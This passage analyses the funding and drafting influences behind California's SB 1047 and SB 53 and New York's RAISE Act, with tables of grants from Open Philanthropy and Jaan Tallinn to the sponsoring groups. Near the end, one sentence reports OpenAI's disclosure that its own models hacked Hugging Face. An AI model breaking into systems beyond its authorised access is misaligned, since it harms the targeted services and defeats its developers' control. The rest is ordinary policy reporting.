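Newsom's working group influenced the limits of SB 53 more than its individual provisions. The group's emphasis on transparency gave Wiener a reason to leave out the ban on risky releases and the duty to build a shutdown capability. The committee wrote that, in deciding whom to cover, the bill drew on SB 1047 and the European Union's AI Act as well as the group's report. Encode and Economic Security California Action had been promoting much of SB 53 a year before the report came out, so the working group can't be credited with everything in it.

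One of the critics' ideas also influenced the bill. The experts advised legislators to concentrate on "marginal risk", the danger AI adds beyond that of older technology, which Martin Casado had stressed in 2024. The committee used this advice to justify the bill's narrow definition of catastrophic risk, which covered only harm to more than 100 people or more than $1 billion in damage, and only if it involved one of four dangerous capabilities. The experts had recommended a way of thinking about risk that someone else had to turn into a definition, so they hadn't necessarily chosen those numbers.

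Companies also influenced the revenue threshold in Wiener's bill. On 7 July 2025, Anthropic published a proposal for transparency rules that mentioned a threshold of $100 million. Nine days later, the committee's analysis recorded that Wiener had agreed to add the same figure to spare smaller start-ups, and cited Anthropic as a source for it. The legislature later raised the threshold to satisfy opponents.

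The committee's amendments also included yearly audits from 2030, which the working group's report supported. The legislature later dropped the audits too, so on this point the bill's opponents influenced the law more than the governor's experts or the committee did.

The Center for AI Safety was no longer a sponsor, but legislators were still encountering its ideas. The committee's analysis quotes Dan Hendrycks at length on how persuasive AI could damage people's ability to agree on basic facts, and it cites his center's statement on extinction. It relies much more on the International AI Safety Report, written by nearly 100 experts from 30 countries. Ball worried that donors decide which experts legislators find. Hendrycks was still easy to find in 2025, but he was one of many experts.

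The analysis lists the sponsors but not who drafted the clauses. Encode, Secure AI Project and Economic Security California Action may well have written some of the wording, as sponsors often do, but they worked within limits that Newsom's experts had made politically necessary. The final law lacks some of the strongest parts of SB 1047. The funded groups can claim a large part in keeping the subject under discussion, but a smaller share of the final decisions than in SB 1047.

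### The RAISE Act

In New York, Assemblymember Alex Bores told Transformer in October 2025 that he had given the leading AI companies an early draft of his bill about a year earlier and a second draft in December 2024, before introducing it in March 2025. He said some offered "very substantive engagement", while others sent no comments and later spent money to defeat the bill. He singled out venture capital groups in California that had declined to send "real red lines", meaning marked-up changes to the text.

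This is Bores's own account, and it served his argument that the opponents had missed their chance. He didn't tell Transformer which companies replied, what he changed for them, or who helped him write the draft he sent out. He said he wanted the bill because companies hadn't lived up to the safety commitments they made to the White House in 2023, which is similar to Calvin's reason for SB 1047.

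The RAISE Act's text also appears to draw on SB 1047. Bores was circulating his first draft at about the time Newsom vetoed that bill. The version that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 had the same size thresholds as SB 1047, the same deadline for incident reports and the same ban on releasing a model that posed an "unreasonable risk of critical harm". Bores or his staff had very probably read SB 1047 closely. The California sponsors could therefore have influenced the RAISE Act without speaking to him, because their bill was public. That would be weak evidence that their donors had bought anything in Albany.

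Governor Kathy Hochul then proposed replacing almost all of the act with the exact words of California's SB 53, and legislators bargained to get some stronger measures back, as City & State reported in *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* (2025). They kept the 72-hour deadline and won a new state office to oversee the companies, but lost the ban on risky releases. The Verge counted that loss among the changes that made the act much friendlier to technology companies.

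Hochul also had reasons unrelated to any donor for matching California. She signed the act a week after President Trump ordered an effort to override state AI laws (Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill* (2025)), and nearly identical rules in two large states are harder to dismiss as a patchwork.

The version that Bores and State Senator Andrew Gounardes got through the legislature had no official outside sponsor. Hochul replaced most of it with text from a California bill that had three, at least one of which had received money from Tallinn's Survival and Flourishing Fund. Her changes gave the industry much of what it wanted, but they probably also increased the share of the act's wording that donor-funded groups had helped draft.

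## How much donor money reached the sponsors

Open Philanthropy and Jaan Tallinn together gave at least $19 million to three of the four sponsors of SB 1047 or SB 53 and to the Center for AI Safety, the charity behind one of those sponsors. About $15 million went to the charity, which wasn't formally a sponsor of either bill. The known grants to the sponsors come to about $4.1 million, all from Tallinn. These are minimum figures, because the sponsors also had donors whose names aren't public.

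### The "$10 million" for the Center for AI Safety

The Center for AI Safety had received more from Open Philanthropy than the nearly $10 million that Dean Ball reported in 2024. The largest grant, recorded in Open Philanthropy's *Center for AI Safety — General Support (2022)* (2022), was for $5.16 million. Good Ventures' *Center for AI Safety — General Support (2023)* (2023) records a second large grant five months later. Good Ventures is the foundation through which Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna pay for many of the grants that Open Philanthropy recommends. Both organisations list the same grants, so adding the two lists together counts the money twice.

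Open Philanthropy also paid for a fellowship for philosophers, a workshop on making AI models harder to trick, and prizes for research competitions. The last grant appears in Good Ventures' *Center for AI Safety — Exit Grant (October 2023)* (2023).

| Date | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| November 2022 | $5,160,000 | General support |
| Probably 2022, since the prizes were for a conference that year | $1,433,000 | Fellowship, workshop and prizes |
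| April 2023 | $4,025,729 | General support |
| October 2023 | $1,866,559 | General support for about one more year |
| Total | $12,485,288 | |

Ball probably counted only the first two general grants, which add up to $9.19 million.

Open Philanthropy called its last grant to the Center an "exit grant", meaning that it was ending its regular support and giving the Center about a year's running costs. It decided this four months before Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047. The timing counts against the critics' account, because a donor who was using the Center to pass a California law would have been unlikely to leave just as the campaign began. But the money was meant to last until about October 2024, so it still helped to keep the Center running the whole time the bill was under consideration.

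The earlier grants fit Ball's argument better. By April 2023, five months before Wiener published his outline, the Center had been awarded more than $9 million in general support. Ball was referring to this period when he complained that donors had decided which experts a legislator would find when he first went looking.

Open Philanthropy's share of the Center's income is unclear. Cause IQ, a database of non-profits' tax returns, lists the Center's total 2022 income as $6,660,060. If the Center counted the whole November grant that year, Open Philanthropy supplied 77 percent of that income. But Grantable's *Center for AI Safety Inc*, which compiles grants from funders' tax filings, dates both of the large general grants to 2023.

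FTX's payments suggest that the later date may be right. In October 2023, the managers of FTX's bankruptcy told a court that FTX had paid the Center $6.5 million between May and September 2022. That is almost as much as the Center's total income for the year, so that total can't also include the November grant. Open Philanthropy's share in 2022 could therefore have been anywhere from very little to about three-quarters.

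The Center depended heavily on one couple's money in 2023 and 2024. Grantable found $13 million in grants to the Center in filings for those years, and 71 percent of it came from Good Ventures, the couple's foundation. Good Ventures' share of the Center's total income was probably somewhat lower, because gifts from individuals don't appear in such filings.

Brian Chau was right that the Center had a link to Sam Bankman-Fried, and the link was large. But FTX made the payments more than a year before SB 1047 existed and was bankrupt by the time the Center set up its lobbying arm.

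Grantable also lists a 2024 grant of $333,333 to the Center from OpenAI's non-profit. The sum was small next to Good Ventures' grants, and its purpose isn't stated. OpenAI opposed SB 1047 that year while the Center's sister organisation was campaigning for it, so a grant doesn't always mean agreement about legislation.

### Whether the charity could lobby with it

A 501(c)(3) charity may use some of its general funds for lobbying. Good Ventures, as a private foundation, may not earmark a grant for lobbying, but a charity that gets a general grant can decide how to spend it. The $1.4 million for the fellowship, workshop and prizes had a fixed purpose, so only the other $11 million was available for a campaign.

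The law then limits how much the charity can spend. Many charities choose a test that sets the limit by formula:

- 20 percent of the first $500,000 that the charity spends on its mission in a year
- 15 percent of the next $500,000
- 10 percent of the next $500,000
- 5 percent of everything above that, up to a total limit of $1 million

A charity that spends $8 million a year could spend up to $550,000 of it on lobbying ($100,000 + $75,000 + $50,000 + $325,000). Charities that don't choose this test face a vaguer rule that lobbying cannot be a "substantial part" of their work. If the Center had given its lobbying arm money without restricting how it could be used, that money would generally have counted towards the limit too.

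So most of Open Philanthropy's $12.5 million could not lawfully have paid for lobbying on SB 1047, and critics who count the whole sum as money behind the bill exaggerate. Their claim that the money paid for expertise is stronger. The law doesn't count most research as lobbying, even if a senator later relies on the researcher's advice.

### The Action Fund's own money

The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which did sponsor SB 1047, is a separate 501(c)(4) organisation and may lobby without these limits. The fund says it was formed in July 2023, according to Intellispect, another site that republishes tax returns. It hired its executive director that September, the same month Wiener published his outline. These dates fit Nathan Calvin's account that the Center created the fund after policymakers started asking for help.

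Tallinn was its most important known donor. His money mostly comes through the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which publishes the amounts:

| Recipient | Late 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Center for AI Safety Action Fund | $600,000 | $1,621,000 | $772,000 |
| Center for AI Safety | $909,154 | $1,146,000 | $433,911 |
| Encode | None listed | $50,000 | $516,000 |
| Secure AI Project | None listed | None listed | $520,000 |

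The figures come from announcements by the Survival and Flourishing Fund (2023) and from its *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024) and *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025). All the grants were for general support. They are technically recommendations, and the fund warns that a few may fall through.

In each round, advisers called recommenders estimate how much good each extra dollar would do at each applicant. Tallinn says how much he wants to defer to each adviser. Software combines these judgments into a list of grants, so he doesn't pick every recipient himself, but he can adjust the final amounts.

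Some groups get an advance before the round is finished. If the advance is smaller than the final recommendation, the fund pays the difference. If it is larger, the group keeps the advance and gets nothing more. For example, Secure AI Project's final recommendation in 2025 was $383,000, but it had already been awarded $520,000, so adding the two figures would overstate what it received.

The Action Fund's income in 2023 was $718,870, according to Cause IQ. If Tallinn's $600,000 all arrived that year, it was 83 percent of the total. The fund's 2024 tax return, reproduced by Siviq, shows income of $3,577,153, and Tallinn's grant would have been 45 percent of that. The public version of the return omits donors' names, as the law allows, so the public can't tell from it who gave the other $1.9 million in contributions. Moskovitz might be among them, but none of the four Open Philanthropy grants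 went to the Action Fund.

The return also shows how small the organisation was. It had four employees during the year and spent $2,394,762, including:

- $501,237 on outside lobbyists
- $476,914 on lawyers
- $570,202 on salaries and benefits, of which Calvin's pay package was $132,280

Dan Hendrycks was its president for about five hours a week and took no pay from it.

The fund lobbied in both Washington and Sacramento, and the return doesn't list the spending separately. But the fund itself could have spent at most $2.4 million on SB 1047 in 2024, and it ended the year with almost $1.2 million of its income unspent. That maximum is far less than Chau's "hundreds of millions of dollars", though Chau's figure described the whole AI safety movement.

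Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, supported SB 1047 and wrote a history of it in autumn 2024. He also advised Tallinn, one of the largest donors to the Action Fund, which sponsored the bill. Alexander was one of six recommenders in the main group of Tallinn's 2024 round, and that group recommended $1,508,000 of the Action Fund's grant. Individual recommendations aren't published, so Alexander may have proposed a large amount or nothing.

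### Encode, Secure AI Project and Economic Security California Action

Encode had little money from Tallinn during the fight over SB 1047. Its only grant from him in the two rounds before 2025 was $50,000. That grant came from a round that ran in the second half of 2024, so some of the money may have arrived after the veto. In 2025 he gave Encode ten times as much. At least $234,000 of this was an advance, so it could have arrived while the legislature was still debating SB 53.

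A three-person group called the Freedom Track recommended $504,000 of the $516,000 2025 grant, and the six people in the main group recommended the other $12,000. One of the three was Zvi Mowshowitz, who later attacked OpenAI on his blog for subpoenaing Encode. His sympathy for Encode was unsurprising, but his list of the subpoena's nine requests is still reliable because OpenAI published the requests itself.

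In August 2025, OpenAI subpoenaed Encode for the date and amount of every donor's contribution. One of those contributions, $50,000 from Tallinn, an investor in Anthropic, was already public.

Omidyar Network's link to Encode is less direct. Omidyar helped start the Responsible Technology Youth Power Fund, one of the seven institutional funders that Encode names. The fund pools money from several foundations, so its support for Encode can't be treated as a grant from Omidyar alone.

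Secure AI Project fits the critics' picture of a small circle better than any other sponsor. One of its founders, Nick Beckstead, had been a program officer at Open Philanthropy, where he helped decide how Moskovitz gave away his money. He then did the same for Bankman-Fried as head of the FTX Future Fund, which made grants to reduce long-term risks. He and his staff resigned in November 2022 as FTX collapsed. Beckstead later led Secure AI Project, which sponsored SB 53 and had a grant from Tallinn.

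Opponents don't seem to have used Beckstead's career in their reported arguments against SB 53. David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, blamed Bankman-Fried's money for public distrust of AI six weeks after the bill became law, but he doesn't appear to have mentioned Beckstead. Perhaps he and the lobbyists didn't know about Beckstead's career. It would have supported a much more specific donor argument than the one Chau used against SB 1047, though it still wouldn't have shown that anything in SB 53 was wrong. It also isn't evidence that FTX money reached Secure AI Project, since FTX had collapsed before the group existed.

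Economic Security California Action isn't listed in any of Tallinn's three grant rounds. Its absence supports the view that it sponsored SB 1047 because of its own concerns, but doesn't show who paid for its work. To show that EA donors funded every sponsor, critics would need a record of a grant to this one, and they haven't produced one.

### What Weiss-Blatt's billion counts

The researcher Nirit Weiss-Blatt first estimated EA donors' spending on AI risk at about half a billion dollars, then raised the estimate to more than $1 billion by November 2025. According to Roytburg, the later figure covers efforts to "study or mitigate" existential risk from AI, including university laboratories, technical research and blogs as well as groups that lobby. It also includes work that the industry wants, because Open Philanthropy has funded research on making AI systems safer at companies such as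 OpenAI and Anthropic.

Weiss-Blatt called Open Philanthropy "by far" the largest donor. Her total grew partly because the donors kept giving. Tallinn's yearly round, for instance, rose from about $20 million in 2024 to $35 million in 2025.

Only a small part of such money went to groups connected to the California bills. Open Philanthropy and Tallinn are known to have given $19 million to the Center and the sponsors, which is less than 2 percent of $1 billion. Adding FTX's $6.5 million keeps the share under 3 percent. The sponsors directly received $4.1 million, or about 0.4 percent.

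In Tallinn's 2025 round, Encode and Secure AI Project, the two SB 53 sponsors among the recipients, received just over $1 million between them, or 3 percent of the total. SecureDNA, which works on screening orders for synthetic DNA, got $1.5 million. Another recipient plans how to feed people after a global disaster. Counting the whole round as money for AI regulation would greatly overstate that funding, since some of the round went to work outside AI and most of the AI money went to research and training.

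A total that combines research funding with payments to lobbyists doesn't show which of the two donors paid for, and someone judging a bill would want to know. Critics are right that research can also affect legislation, but other researchers can check a paper, while a payment to a lobbyist buys meetings and advice on tactics.

Sacks ignored this distinction when he complained of "propaganda money". According to Roytburg, he claimed that Open Philanthropy's funding had bought a worldwide publicity campaign. Total spending on studying and reducing risk can't support that claim. He would have needed to separate out what donors spent on advertising, press work and public campaigns, and then show that people who saw them changed their minds.

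### Whether the movement is "top down"

Weiss-Blatt's claim that the movement is "top down" doesn't depend on the size of her total. If a few donors fund most of the organisations, the movement could be top-down even if those donors spend little.

Her claim describes some of the sponsors well. The Center got most of its recorded grants from one foundation. The Action Fund seems to have got most of its first year's income from Tallinn. A former grantmaker led Secure AI Project, which also received an early grant from the same donor. None of the three appears to have started as a group of concerned citizens that found a funder later.

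Tallinn also funded organisations that helped shape what people heard about the bills. The AI Policy Institute, which published polls favourable to SB 1047, received $142,000 in 2024 and $1,635,000 in 2025. The Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, which publishes Transformer, received $783,000 in 2025. Transformer has reported in detail on SB 53 and the RAISE Act, and it criticised AI safety groups for hiding their donors, so the grant hasn't made its coverage uncritical. But a legislator could have met an advocate and read a poll and a news article without realising that Tallinn had helped fund all three.

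Encode doesn't fit as well, because it had been running for four years before the $50,000 grant, and Tallinn's larger grant came after it had made its name on SB 1047. The unions that supported the bills fit even less well, because most of their money comes from members' dues.

Tallinn also funded people who disagreed with the sponsors. His rounds gave the Foundation for American Innovation, a centre-right think tank, $518,000 in 2024 and $777,000 in 2025, which was more than Encode got. Ball, who made the fullest version of the donor argument, joined the think tank in 2025 after leaving the White House. These were general grants, and nothing suggests that they paid his salary. By the donor argument's reasoning, he could still be called a beneficiary of Tallinn's money, but that would not make his criticism of SB 1047 any better or worse.

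Weiss-Blatt and Matthew Adelstein, the student blogger who answered her, disagree partly about what "the movement" includes. She is largely right about the professional organisations that specialise in catastrophic risk. Adelstein's description of the wider scene as "more fragmented and less sinister" is also fair, because hundreds of groups can share a few funders and still want different things.

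### Comparing the opponents' spending in Sacramento

California's lobbying reports don't allow a precise comparison. A company or association that employs lobbyists must tell the state every quarter how much it spent in total and which bills it lobbied on, but not how much it spent on each. Google, Meta and the California Chamber of Commerce had other interests in Sacramento, including privacy, taxes and employment law, so their totals would greatly overstate what they spent against SB 1047 or SB 53. Counting only the lobbyists who specialised in AI would understate it.

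The sponsors' lobbying figures don't show how much they spent on each bill either. The Action Fund's $501,237 for outside lobbyists covers a full year and more than one bill. Encode reported spending $50,000 on federal lobbying in a July 2025 disclosure (U.S. Senate, 2025), but that figure doesn't measure its work on SB 53, a state bill.

The evidence is better on what each side could afford. The Action Fund had four employees, and Encode had three full-time staff in 2025. The large AI companies could draw on permanent lobbying teams, trade associations and outside law firms they already paid. State records and advertising archives allow a closer estimate in New York, where one coalition spent or committed at least $300,000 against the RAISE Act and other bills in 2025. The opponents in California very probably had more to spend than the sponsors, but any exact ratio would be a guess.

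### The new donors of 2026

The mix of people who fund AI safety groups is changing. In August 2026, Pirate Wires' *Misanthropic Altruism* predicted that the stock market listings of OpenAI and Anthropic would release well over $100 billion that their staff and founders had pledged to charity, and that much of this would pass through a few EA organisations, such as Coefficient Giving. Anthropic went public in November.

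Money from Anthropic's employees came too late to support any of the three bills, but it could soon reach their sponsors. Encode refuses donations from executives of frontier AI companies but accepts them from ordinary employees. That policy made more sense when an ordinary employee could give a few thousand dollars. If many of Anthropic's engineers can now give millions, Encode could follow its policy and still depend on people whose wealth comes from a company it wants the state to regulate. Critics would then have a stronger case for asking about financial interests than they had in 2024, when most of the known money came from Moskovitz and Tallinn.

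Encode's funders came under attack again that autumn. In *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative*, an investigation for the conservative student paper The Stanford Review, Wang (2026) accused effective altruists of a "premeditated effort" to win support for slowing AI down. In July, Encode had helped organise an open letter in which about 1,300 employees of the leading AI companies asked the government to slow the automation of AI development. Wang connected Encode to effective altruism through the funders Encode listed on its website, including Tallinn's fund.

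The grants above confirm the connection, but a half-million-dollar grant to a group that helped with the letter doesn't explain why 1,300 people signed it, many against their employers' commercial interests. The letter followed OpenAI's disclosure that its own models had hacked Hugging Face, which gave the signers an obvious reason to sign. Wang's article is also about events after all three bills had become law or failed, so it adds little to the case against them.

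In 2024 Chau thought the donors were so frightened of AI that they would wreck an industry. Criticism from the left has gone in the opposite direction. Hauser (2026) argued in *Taking AI Safety Seriously*, published in The American Prospect, that people who really believed AI might wipe out humanity would accept sacrifices and imperfect policies to prevent it, as a patient accepts chemotherapy. He doubted that AI safety advocates and their "effective altruist funders" were behaving that way, and suspected that the funders weren't frightened enough to give up what they would otherwise prefer.
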